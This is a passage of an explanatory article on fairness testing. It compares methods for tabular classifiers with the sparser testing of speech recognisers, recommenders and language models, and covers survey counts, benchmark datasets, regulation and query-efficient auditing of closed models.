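# Fairness testing of speech, recommender and language-generation systems compared with tabular classifiers

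## How a fairness test works on a tabular classifier

Fairness testing is the branch of software testing that checks whether a program treats people worse because of their sex, race, accent, age or a similar trait. A fairness test runs the program on chosen inputs and flags unequal treatment, or unequal results between groups. The practice developed around tabular classifiers, which read a row of named columns, such as income, age and savings, and return one of a few labels, such as "approve" or "refuse". Far fewer tests have been designed for speech recognisers, recommenders and programs that write text, and the problems these systems raise are easiest to understand by starting with the tabular case.

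*Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), defines a fairness bug as any imperfection that keeps software from meeting its required fairness condition, and fairness testing as any activity that reveals such bugs by running the code. This definition excludes inspecting the code by hand and proving properties of it mathematically. It also does not specify the fairness condition, and the choice of condition can change whether a system passes.

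### One loan model, two tests

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to decide on loans. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and the classifier approves 500 of the men and 350 of the women. The approval rates are 0.50 and 0.35, a difference of 0.15, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70. Sex is the sensitive attribute, meaning the trait on which the tester suspects unequal treatment.

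A common benchmark for the ratio is the four-fifths rule, from the hiring guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The guidelines generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024), though the agency has moved to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The loan model's ratio is 0.70, and it would need to approve 50 more women to reach 0.80. The guidelines make allowance for small samples. If 20 men and 20 women had applied and the model had approved ten men and seven women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but chance could easily produce it. A gap narrower than one-fifth can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant.

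Comparing approval rates is a test of group fairness, which is equality between groups of some statistic. The approval rate is only one candidate. Suppose the bank somehow knew who would repay:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 420 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 450 (75%) | 315 (75%) |
| Approved, among those who would default | 50 of 400 (12.5%) | 35 of 580 (6%) |

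With the same 500 and 350 approvals, the model fails statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates. It passes equal opportunity, which requires only that good borrowers of both sexes have the same chance of a loan. It fails equalized odds, which also requires equal chances among bad borrowers. Chen and colleagues point out that some fairness definitions conflict, and that some pairs are mathematically impossible to satisfy together, so a tester has to choose a definition before the test can give a result.

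The other way to test the model uses pairs of records instead of group totals. The tester copies each of the 2,000 records, changes only the entry in the sex column, and runs the classifier on the copy. The original and its edited copy are called a counterfactual pair because they are meant to differ only in the sensitive attribute. The tester then counts the pairs in which the decision changes.

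Suppose the count for this bank is zero because the classifier ignores the sex column. It decides on income and savings, and the women in this pool of applicants have less of both. The model passes the flip test but still fails the four-fifths rule. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes a similar case from 2016, in which Amazon's software for choosing free same-day delivery areas left out minority neighbourhoods. The software did not use race as an input, but other inputs were correlated with race.

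A second bank's model approves 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, so the ratio is 1.00. Among borderline applicants, though, it approves homeowners only if they are men and renters only if they are women. If there are 60 borderline men and 60 borderline women in each housing category, flipping the sex column changes 240 of the 2,000 decisions, or 12 percent. The approval rates don't reveal these two biases because they cancel out in the totals.

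Galhotra and colleagues tested a decision-tree classifier, trained on US census data to predict income, that its designers had built to avoid discriminating by sex. The gap between the sexes in favourable outcomes was 0.52 percent, but flipping the sex entry changed the prediction for 11.27 percent of inputs. Altering race, which the designers had not tried to protect in that version, changed the prediction for 38.40 percent of inputs.

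The two tests can also disagree because they run on different populations. If every possible combination of column values is counted once, men and women have the same distribution of incomes and savings. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the gap in approval rates then cannot exceed the share of decisions that flip. The first bank's result is possible only because income and sex are correlated among its real applicants. A tester who draws artificial records at random will therefore miss the kind of gap the four-fifths rule is meant to catch.

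### What counts as a failure

The flip test checks a form of individual fairness, the requirement that people alike in the relevant respects be treated alike. The result depends on how "alike" is defined. In fairness through awareness, a general version listed by Chen and colleagues, the tester supplies one measure of distance between people and another between outcomes, and the distance between two people's outcomes must never exceed the distance between the people. The flip test simply counts two applicants as alike if every column but sex matches. A stricter definition, counterfactual fairness, also adjusts the columns that sex influences, which requires a theory of how the columns affect one another.

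Any software test needs a test oracle, the rule for deciding whether an output counts as a fault. The oracle is easy to define for a program that computes square roots, since the root of 9, for example, is known to be 3. A loan decision usually has no known correct answer to check against, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. This also makes the table above hard to fill in for a real lender.

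When testers flip the sex column, they don't need to know whether an applicant deserves the loan, only that the answer should be the same for both members of the pair. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. It states how the output should change when the input changes in a particular way, and it is used when no correct answer is known. Here, swapping the sex entry should leave the output unchanged. This saves a great deal of labour, because a computer can generate and check millions of pairs without a person judging any single decision. The approval-rate test also has an oracle (a rule for deciding whether the system passes), but it is more open to dispute because somebody has to choose the threshold and defend it.

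### How the tools search for failures

A bank's past applicants are a small sample of the records its model might one day receive, so most tools make up new ones. The simplest method is random sampling. Themis, the tool that Galhotra and colleagues built, needs only a program it can run and a description of valid inputs. It fills in the columns at random, tries every value of the sensitive attribute, and notes whether the output changes. After r records, with a share p of them failing, it computes a margin of error:

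error = z × √(p(1 − p) / r)

where z depends on the confidence the user wants. Themis stops once the error drops below the user's limit. At 99 percent confidence and a margin of five percentage points, about 660 records are enough even in the worst case.

Checking every combination of columns requires many more tests, because the number of combinations doubles with each column added. Themis reduces the number it has to test. If changing race alone flips too many decisions, then changing race and age together must flip at least as many, so Themis can skip the larger set. In an experiment on 20 systems, this reduced the number of flip tests by a factor of 148 on average, although a few extreme cases raise that average and the geometric mean is about 26.

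Random sampling works well for estimating how often a model fails, but it is an inefficient way to collect failures. Developers want many failing records because they can add some of them to the training data and retrain the model. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) reports random tests on six classifiers trained on census data, with sex as the sensitive attribute. For one of them, a support vector machine, only 0.18 percent of the random inputs failed.

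Aequitas starts by testing random records, then searches near those that fail, meaning that flipping the sex entry changes the model's output. It takes a failing record, moves one non-sensitive column up or down by one step, flips the sex entry and checks the result. Small changes of input rarely change a model's output much, so the neighbours of a failing record will probably fail too. The most elaborate version of Aequitas also records which columns and directions have produced failures, and chooses those more often. Aequitas generated on average 9.6 times as many failing inputs as random testing. Retraining on a portion of them reduced the share of failing inputs by 43.2 percent on average.

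Those success rates measure how well the search finds failing inputs, not the model's rate of discrimination. For a classifier designed with fairness in mind, 70 percent of the inputs that Aequitas generated failed, while the share of failing inputs estimated by uniform random sampling was just under 4 percent.

ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder) doesn't have to guess which way to shift a record's columns, but it needs access to the model's internals. In *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed it for neural networks, where a tester can compute the gradient. The gradient measures how strongly, and in which direction, a small change in each column would move the output. ADF computes it for a record and its sex-flipped twin, then shifts the columns where the two gradients have the same sign. It applies the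 same shifts to both records, so they still differ only in sex. The aim is to push the pair towards the model's decision boundary until one record lands on each side.

The worked example is a census record of a man who works 40 hours a week and whose country of birth is missing. Flipping the sex entry does not change the predicted income band. ADF then changes five other columns, including hours, from 40 to 41, and country, from the code for "missing" to the last valid country code. Flipping sex now changes the prediction, so the record fails the test. ADF next searches nearby records, this time favoring changes to columns that barely affect the output, so that the failure persists. Changing the hours back to 40 produces a second failing record.

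On tabular data, ADF produced about 24 times as many failing records as Aequitas, but a failing record need not resemble any past or future applicant. Country codes, for example, have no natural order, so a small numerical change in the code does not indicate that the two people are similar.

Testing can find counter-examples to fairness but cannot prove a classifier fair, as *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) points out. A search that finds no failures may have missed them, and this is more likely when failures are rare. If 1 percent of possible inputs fail, a thousand random draws will almost certainly include at least one failure. If 0.18 percent fail, as with the support vector machine above, a thousand draws will miss them all about one time in six.

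Most of these methods test for individual fairness. *Search-Based Fairness Testing* (Mamman, Imam and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies of search-based tools, of which two dealt with group fairness.

### What the method takes for granted

The loan test runs smoothly because of four things about the loan model that are easy to overlook.

- There is a column that holds the attribute. The tester knows which applicants are women because the table records it. An audio file has no such field, and neither does a typed question.
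- The tester can edit that column and still have a usable record. Zhang and colleagues note that the columns of a table are relatively independent, so a tool can choose new values one at a time, whereas each word in a text is tied to the words around it. To test text classifiers they had to draw up lists of sensitive terms by hand, with 160 values for "country" alone. (Whether such an edit changes only the attribute is a further question, and a disputed one even for tables.)
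- The output is a single label, and two labels either match or they do not. Galhotra and colleagues saw the limit of this early on. Their example is the travel site Orbitz, whose software led Apple users to higher-priced hotels. To say whether two orderings of hotels differ enough to matter, someone who knows the business has to write a measure of distance between them.
- Each decision affects one person. The applicant supplies the record and bears the result, so it is clear whose treatment the test should compare.

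A speech recogniser returns a transcript. The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If a caller says "please transfer forty dollars to my sister" and the transcript reads "please transfer fourteen dollars to sister", the transcript has one substitution and one deletion in seven words, for a word error rate of 2/7, or about 0.29. A tester can average this rate over groups of speakers and compare the averages, much as they would compare approval rates. A flip test can't be run the same way as on a table, because a recording has no accent column to edit. The error rate also weights every word equally, though for this caller "fourteen" is a much worse mistake than the missing "my".

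A recommender returns a ranked list, which affects at least two groups of people: the users who read it and the sellers, musicians or job candidates who appear on it. The people on the list care about exposure, the attention they can expect from their place in the ranking. A language generator returns free text of any length, and it may return different text when someone sends the same prompt twice. Two answers to a counterfactual pair may therefore differ only by chance, and the rule that worked for loans, which treats any difference within a pair as a fault, would flag almost every pair.

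These systems can also cause different kinds of harm. An allocative harm is a loss of resources, opportunities or usable service, such as refusing a woman a loan that an identical man would get. A speech recogniser that garbles one accent also causes allocative harm, because people with that accent get a worse product. A representational harm is a demeaning, stereotyped or missing portrayal of a group, as when a story generator makes every nurse a woman and every surgeon a man. The loan test doesn't need to check for representational harm, because the outputs "approve" and "refuse" don't portray anyone. A system that generates reference letters can cause both harms if it describes a woman as pleasant where it would have described a man as brilliant, and she loses the job as a result.

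## How uneven the testing has been

Research on fairness testing leans heavily towards tables. Chen and colleagues sorted the 100 papers in their survey by the kind of data that the tested software takes in, and 55 percent dealt with tables. Text and images had 24 percent each, while speech and recommendation had about 1 percent each. (The shares add up to more than 100 percent because five papers cover more than one kind of data.) The public datasets and open-source tools that the survey lists lean the same way:

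| Kind of data | Papers | Papers in software-engineering venues | Public datasets (of 48) | Tools for this kind only (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 55% | 79% | 21 | 24 |
| Text | 24% | 17% | 14 | 9 |
| Images | 24% | 8% | 8 | 3 |
| Speech | about 1% | – | 2 | 1 |
| Recommendation | about 1% | – | 3 | 0 |

The last column omits four tools. Three handle tables together with text or face images, and one is for machine-learning models in general.

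The figure for text overstates how much language generation has been tested. Only nine of the 100 papers deal with conversational systems or language generation, while 49 test income prediction and 33 test credit risk. Many of the other text papers test programs that label text, such as sentiment analysers, which decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. These labels are as easy to compare as loan decisions.

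The number of recommender papers depends a little on whether ranking systems are included. Chen and colleagues list two papers under recommender systems and discuss another five on ranking systems, such as those used in hiring and university admissions. Speech recognition has a single paper.

Software-engineering venues published 49 percent of the papers and account for most of the skew towards tabular data. If 79 percent of their papers are about tabular data, then only about a third of the papers published elsewhere are, about the same share as text and slightly less than images. Speech and recommendation are rare in both groups.

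### How the survey found its papers

On 12 March 2023 Chen and colleagues ran 48 searches on DBLP, a computer science bibliography. Each search paired "fair", "bias" or "discrimination" with one of 16 other words, such as "software", "learning", "bug" or "test". Two team members picked 67 papers by hand from the 7,674 hits. The team then followed references backwards and citations forwards, which added 25 more. Finally, they sent their draft to the researchers whose work they had collected, who suggested 15 further papers, eight of which qualified.

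Speech researchers often use other words. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fairness across speech recognition, speech synthesis and related tasks. Its search terms included "equity", "disparity", "inclusive" and "underrepresented", and words for groups of speakers, such as "accent", "dialect" and "dysarthria" (a disorder that makes speech hard to articulate). A paper titled "Accent disparities in speech recognition" would match none of the 48 searches on DBLP. One of the 16 paired words was "recogniz", which finds "recognizing" but not "recognition". Following citations can recover such papers, but only where people who test software and people who study speech cite each other.

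Choosing papers for the survey also required judgment. The survey includes papers on testing and leaves out those that discuss definitions of fairness without testing anything. A study that measures error rates by accent could be included or left out, depending on whether it is presented as a test.

The survey's timing matters most for language generation. Its search ran less than four months after ChatGPT's public release, so it predates most tests of large language models, the systems behind such chatbots.

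In an earlier survey, *Software Fairness* (2022), Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues reached a similar result, but their selection of papers has a similar slant. They started with 420 papers and kept 164, dropping, among others, those that did not treat fairness analysis as part of software engineering. In the remaining papers, they found that software engineers had "barely studied" audio, images and text. This supports the count for software engineering but doesn't show how much work other fields have done.

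### What a tester can actually run

A paper can describe a method without providing a tool that other testers can use. In *From Literature to Practice*, Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024) tried to install and run all 41 tools to see whether a professional tester could get each one working within two hours, consulting the accompanying research paper if necessary. They took the list of tools from Chen and colleagues, so the tool count is not independent evidence of the imbalance.

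Five tools passed, all of them for tabular data, which left no working tool for testing speech recognisers or chatbots. The other tools failed because of outdated programming languages, conflicts between software packages, broken links or missing instructions. Of the five that passed, only scikit-fairness still received regular updates.

That result is weaker evidence of neglect than it first appears, because 19 of the 24 tools made only for tables also failed. If the five working tools had been drawn at random from the 41, all five would have been for tables alone about one time in 18. Abandoned research software is a problem for the whole field. Speech has no alternative when a tool is abandoned, because its only entry is AequeVox, which simulates different listening conditions and compares how well recognition holds up for different groups.

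### Neglected, or studied under other names?

Chen and colleagues take the low counts as evidence that speech and recommendation are underexplored, and they call for more research on both. If that reading is right, systems that millions of people use have received much less fairness testing than loan models.

Researchers may instead have studied these systems all along, but under different names and in different journals. Lin and colleagues draw on more than 400 studies of speech technology, four times the number of papers in the whole fairness-testing survey. Soremekun and colleagues describe a 2020 review by Blodgett and colleagues of 146 papers on bias in language-processing systems, six times as many as Chen and colleagues found for text three years later. Soremekun and colleagues also point to separate surveys of fairness in ranking and in recommendation, but give no paper count for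 either.

These totals count different things. Lin and colleagues included any study that has speech as its main input or output and addresses bias, fairness or equity. Their 400 studies therefore include work that need not involve a test, such as methods for reducing bias, research on stereotypes in speech systems, and discussions of how to govern the collection of recordings.

Speech studies that measure unfairness usually run a recogniser on a fixed set of recordings and compare error rates between groups. Lin and colleagues cite work showing, for instance, that commercial recognisers transcribe second-language speakers less accurately in automatically scored job interviews, and that medical dictation software makes more errors on accented speech. Such studies are good evidence that a disparity exists, but they are less useful to a developer who wants to find unknown faults before a release.

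Tools such as Aequitas generate new test inputs. A developer can run them on every release, and each run can reveal failures that nobody had thought to look for.

A developer with access to a fixed set of recordings can also use it as a repeatable check. Suppose a recogniser gets 20 words in 100 wrong for speakers with one accent and 10 in 100 for everyone else. Running the next version on the same recordings will show whether the gap has narrowed. But if nobody in the recordings mentions a sum of money, the check will never reveal that the recogniser transcribes "forty" as "fourteen" for speakers with that accent.

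*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists other drawbacks of fixed test sets for language models: they are expensive to label, their variety is limited, and they may leak into a model's training data. Such a leak can make the model look better than it is.

Measuring a disparity differs from searching for faults, but this distinction does not neatly separate speech research from research on tables. Chen and colleagues allow a fairness test to use existing data as well as generated inputs. They explain that testers of group fairness can often use real-world data, and nearly all the input-generation techniques they list serve individual fairness. Since 46 percent of the papers they cover concern group fairness alone, much of the tabular literature probably relies on existing data too. *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*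 (2026) argues that current methods often depend on benchmark datasets with narrow distributions, which leave out underrepresented groups.

The same standard has to apply to speech and tabular studies. If running a model on stored data and comparing groups counts as fairness testing, many speech studies qualify, and the 1 percent figure is far too low. Counting only tests that generate new inputs would exclude most of those studies, but also many of the studies on tabular data.

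Researchers have documented the unequal performance of speech systems at length, but there is a stronger case that they have neglected reusable tools that search for new faults. Recommenders are harder to judge, because the existence of separate surveys shows that the field is active but not how much of its work consists of tests.

### What has changed since 2024

*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) is the closest thing to a newer count. It reviews 95 peer-reviewed studies, with the search last updated in September 2025. It covers methods for reducing bias as well as testing, and it counts datasets rather than types of system.

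Fairness testing still relies mostly on tabular data. The nine most used datasets in the 95 studies are all tabular. The Adult Census Income dataset appears in 48 studies, German Credit in 37, and COMPAS, a set of criminal records for predicting reoffending, in 30.

Like the earlier counts, this one misses work outside software engineering, and perhaps more of it. Nepomuceno and Petrillo searched for papers containing both "software" and "fairness", and a study of accents in speech recognition may well contain neither word. They also excluded studies that compare several models on datasets without a substantive analysis of fairness. Their figures show that software engineers still work mainly with tabular data, but can't show whether researchers in other fields do too.

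Language models are the clearest exception. Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 studies, published through April 2026, that connect large language models with metamorphic testing. Seventy of the studies use metamorphic testing to test language models or systems built on them. The review's discussion of fairness and bias covers 13 works, including one on text-to-image models.

At least four of the 13 date from 2025, and they already address different parts of a tester's job:

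- *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (2025) examines which tests to run first, so that faults appear sooner.
- *GenFair* (2025) generates varied prompts to expose bias against people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group.
- *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tests models that look up documents before they answer. Zheng and colleagues report that small demographic changes broke up to a third of the metamorphic relations in this work.
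- *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out what a fairness test case should specify, from the purpose of the prompt to the threshold for failure.

After that review closed, *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for paired fairness tests of language models, went onto a public register on 29 October 2026, with its hypotheses and a list of what it will not test. In its first field test, human reviewers with a checklist found defects in the test items that an automated audit of the items' structure could not detect, which is a problem for anyone who generates such tests automatically.

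A rough check found no comparable growth for speech or recommendation. One search for each, covering preprints since 2024, returned no new test of this kind, while at least five such works on language models appeared in 2025 and 2026.

The comparison is uneven because most of the language-model works came from a systematic review, while each zero came from a single search. Like the DBLP searches, those searches could also have missed work that goes by another name. The check reasonably supports the view that fairness testing of language models is now ahead. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has built a new test for a speech recogniser or a recommender, since one overlooked paper would disprove that.

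## Why tables came first: data, law and access

A researcher testing a tabular classifier can download the data in minutes, train a model on a laptop and query it for free. Testing a commercial speech recogniser requires recordings, information about the speakers and payment for every minute of audio. These practical differences largely explain why more than half of the papers that Chen and colleagues counted deal with tabular data. The law probably contributed too, because it had long involved counting hiring and lending decisions. Some of these causes have since weakened.

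### Three convenient tables

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, traced the data behind 558 articles on fairness published between 2014 and mid-2021. They found 226 datasets. More than 100 of these appeared only once, while three tables turned up again and again:

| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the data | Respondents to a US census survey, March 1994 | Defendants in Broward County, Florida, 2013–2014 | Borrowers at a bank in southern Germany, 1973–1975 |
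| What a model predicts | Income above $50,000 | A new jail booking within two years | Payment of every instalment on time |
| Articles using it | 118 | 81 | 35 |

All three are public, small enough for a laptop, and appear to record the sensitive attribute in a column. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first fairness paper to use Adult appeared in 2009, and that the dataset was chosen partly because it has columns for age, sex and race. Later researchers had good reason to reuse the same tables, because they could compare their methods with earlier ones. By 2021, more than 300 fairness papers had used Adult.

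Critics say the tables represent real decisions poorly. Fabris and colleagues call Adult's prediction task contrived, because predicting whether somebody earns more than $50,000 has little social use. The cut-off also distorts the results. In 1994 the median US income was $26,000, and about 89 percent of women and 88 percent of Black people earned less than $50,000. A model can therefore be right about nearly nine women in ten by predicting a low income for all of them. Ding and colleagues found that a standard model was right for 92.7 percent of the women and 91.4 percent of the Black people in Adult, compared with 85 percent of everyone. These results are atypical, because models usually do worse on disadvantaged groups.

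Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset from census records that give actual incomes, then tried cut-offs from $6,000 to $70,000 to see how much the choice matters. Making the model predict high incomes equally often for each group reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A method for reducing bias can therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on Adult but much more on other data.

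COMPAS has a more realistic task. Journalists at ProPublica compiled it to check a commercial risk-scoring tool, also called COMPAS, for racial bias. But its labels record arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. If officers watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will look more likely to reoffend even if they behave like everyone else. A classifier can pass the equal opportunity test on these labels and still be unfair when judged against actual offences.

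The German Credit table stores sex and marital status together as one code. A single value covers both unmarried men and women who are married, separated or divorced, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex from it. Many researchers have inferred sex from it anyway, relying on faulty documentation, and some continued for years after a corrected version came out in 2019. A flip test on this code therefore does not reliably change an applicant's sex. The table also leaves out all the applicants the bank refused.

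These habits persist. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, a software-fairness study from April 2026, takes all six of its tasks from Adult, COMPAS and a credit table. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that even studies comparing several datasets tend to reuse the same benchmarks. It tries to avoid this reuse by running eight evaluations, with newer census data in place of Adult.

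Better datasets have made it easier for researchers to move away from Adult, but many of them are also tabular. Ding and colleagues released five prediction tasks on income, employment, health insurance, moving house and commuting, with up to 3.2 million records each. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) describes FairGround, a collection of 44 annotated tables, nearly 60 percent of them from the United States.

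A lack of public data can't fully explain why tables came first, though. Fabris and colleagues also counted 16 articles that used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and 14 that used MovieLens, a set of film ratings. Their search covered machine-learning, computer-vision and fairness conferences but not the specialist conferences on speech and recommendation, so it probably missed more articles of this kind.

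### Laws that count decisions

American discrimination law grew around employment, housing and credit, through the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. In each area, a person either gets the job, home or loan or doesn't, so a court or regulator can count outcomes by group. The four-fifths rule turns the count into simple arithmetic, which fairness researchers could apply to classifiers almost unchanged. The law explains the choice of German Credit as a dataset better than the choice of Adult, which contains no decision by an employer or a lender.

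In the United States, federal pressure to run such counts has weakened. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, meaning practices that look neutral but harm one group more. The EEOC has also moved to withdraw its hiring guidelines. But workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact in employment into the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute.

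New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring and promotion tools no more than a year before an employer uses them. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity or, for tools that produce scores, the share of each group that scores above the median. A language model that scores CVs can fall under this law, but the audit reduces its output to one number per candidate, much like a loan model's. If the model also writes candidate summaries, the audit doesn't cover their wording.

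The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) reaches recommenders more directly. The EDPB, the EU's board of data-protection regulators, writes in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms and search engines to manage systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. "Very large" means more than 45 million users in the EU. Companies must consider discrimination as one of these risks, according to Bruns's notes on a lecture by digital-platform researcher Katrin Weller (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

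The European Commission also added a chatbot, ChatGPT, to its DSA list in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. It listed ChatGPT as a search engine because ChatGPT includes search functions and the DSA has no category for large AI services.

The DSA doesn't prescribe a fairness measure or a threshold for failure, so a platform could meet its reporting duty without publishing how its recommendations differ between groups. Companies assess their own risks, and outside auditors then review the assessments. Scott and Jahangir (2026), who built a searchable library of the resulting reports, describe them in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Public pressure also seems to centre on issues other than group comparisons. A campaign group's review of enforcement, *What the first half of 2026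 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), concentrates on children's safety and addictive design.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a duty to test. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use, so the duty can apply to systems that process speech or text. Software that scores recorded job interviews would probably qualify, while an ordinary dictation app or music recommender would not. Here too, the requirements fall mainly on systems that inform decisions about people.

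Nobody has to comply with Article 10 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the bodies writing the technical standards had also missed two deadlines and published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Companies still lack an official European standard for examining bias.

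The law therefore only partly explains why fairness testing began with tabular classifiers. European law now extends beyond hiring and lending, but New York's instructions for a test, which are the most exact, still require an auditor to count selections.

### The missing column

To compare groups, a tester has to know which group each person belongs to. Census interviewers asked the people in the Adult dataset directly. A music service has records of what its listeners played but usually not of their race or whether they have a disability, and it may have even less information about the musicians.

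Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, give fairly direct evidence that this limits research. They sorted studies of recommenders built on language models by the source of the bias and by who it harms. Many studies looked at demographic bias against users, but hardly any looked at it against providers, the people or firms being recommended. Ma and colleagues partly attribute this gap to the data, which rarely record providers' demographic traits, and they warn that it does not show the problem is unimportant.

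Testers can ask speakers for labels. Several collections of recorded speech contain labels that the speakers volunteered, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a recogniser gets 15% of words wrong for people with mild speech impairments and 30% for people with severe ones, and that each group has 500 users. The true average is 22.5%. If 300 of the first group disclose their impairment and only 100 of the second do, the tester will measure 18.75% and overestimate the service's accuracy. The company must also protect the health data it collects by asking.

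The alternative is to infer the label from a name, a voice or a way of writing, but mislabelling people can shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 20 words in 100 wrong for speakers with one accent and 10 in 100 for everyone else. If the two groups are the same size and an accent detector mislabels one speaker in five in each, at random, the tester will measure error rates of 18 and 12 in 100, a gap of 6 points instead of 10.

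Mistakes that aren't random can have the opposite effect. If the detector picks up only the strongest accents, and the recogniser makes the most errors on these, the measured gap may be too wide. Even accurate inference intrudes on privacy, because the company now holds a guess about something the person never chose to reveal. The EDPB raises concerns about the accuracy and transparency of recommender systems' inferences.

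European law gives extra protection to certain personal data, including data on ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a tester can record them under the ordinary privacy rules. The AI Act originally had an exception for using the specially protected data to check for bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses this exception in detail.

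The July 2026 amendment replaced this exception with a wider one, Article 4a, which also covers companies that deploy high-risk systems and anyone who provides or deploys other AI systems. A speech or recommendation company can now use it, on several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data, secures them and controls who can see them.
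- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

Privacy regulators asked in January for the wider exception to apply only where "strictly necessary", the National Law Review reported, and the final text includes that phrase. The ban on sharing could make outside audits awkward, since a company can't simply hand its labelled records to an auditor. The article also creates no obligation to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category. Missing labels remain a problem in late 2026, but European companies have a clearer legal route to collecting them than a year ago.

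Testers of language models can avoid the problem by inventing the people they describe in prompts. A tester who writes about a 60-year-old woman, for example, already knows her age and sex. This may be one reason fairness tests for language models have multiplied faster than tests for speech or recommendation. The method only works for traits that the tester can state or suggest in words, and it doesn't show how the system treats its actual users.

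### Closed systems and the price of a query

A company that sells access to its model charges for queries and may limit how many can be made. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, add that large audits can raise privacy concerns and conflict with European rules against collecting more personal data than necessary.

Testers often save money by using a fixed set of hand-written sentences, which may not resemble what people actually write. Hartmann and colleagues instead choose real examples more carefully. Their method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), works on models that score text, for example for toxicity. It estimates the gap between two groups in AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

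The audit runs in rounds:

1. The auditor sends a small, balanced sample of texts to the closed model and records the scores.
2. On a local computer, the auditor trains two stand-in models. Both must roughly match the scores seen so far, but one makes the gap between the groups as wide as possible and the other makes it as narrow as possible.
3. These two gaps give an upper and a lower estimate of the real one.
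4. The auditor finds the texts on which the stand-ins disagree most and sends those to the closed model next.
5. The rounds continue until the two estimates are close enough together, and the auditor reports the midpoint.

Hartmann and colleagues compared this with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random from each group. They tried both methods on two systems and averaged over 20 runs:

| System | Error allowed in the gap | Queries with BAFA | Queries with stratified sampling |
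|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector with planted bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector with planted bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, a factor of 41, came from a detector that the team had deliberately trained on wrong labels, which gave it a gap of about 0.14. On the commercial model, the saving was about fivefold at the stricter setting and much smaller at the looser one. The looser setting isn't much use on that model, because an error of 0.05 could hide the real gap, which was between 0.02 and 0.045.

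BAFA also requires a pool of texts for which the auditor knows both the right answer and the group, so it reduces the access an auditor needs but does not solve the problem of missing labels. It measures gaps in scores, so a tester comparing free-text answers would first need a way to score them.

For outsiders testing recommenders, getting data is often a bigger problem than paying for queries. What a person sees depends on their own history and on what everyone else has clicked, and outsiders have neither set of data. Article 40 of the DSA requires very large platforms to give researchers access to data. According to Bruns's notes, Weller considers this helpful but imperfect.

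Researchers also get access slowly. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan from the social network X to meet its duties on transparency and researcher access, and gave X six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

### How fairness testing is done at work

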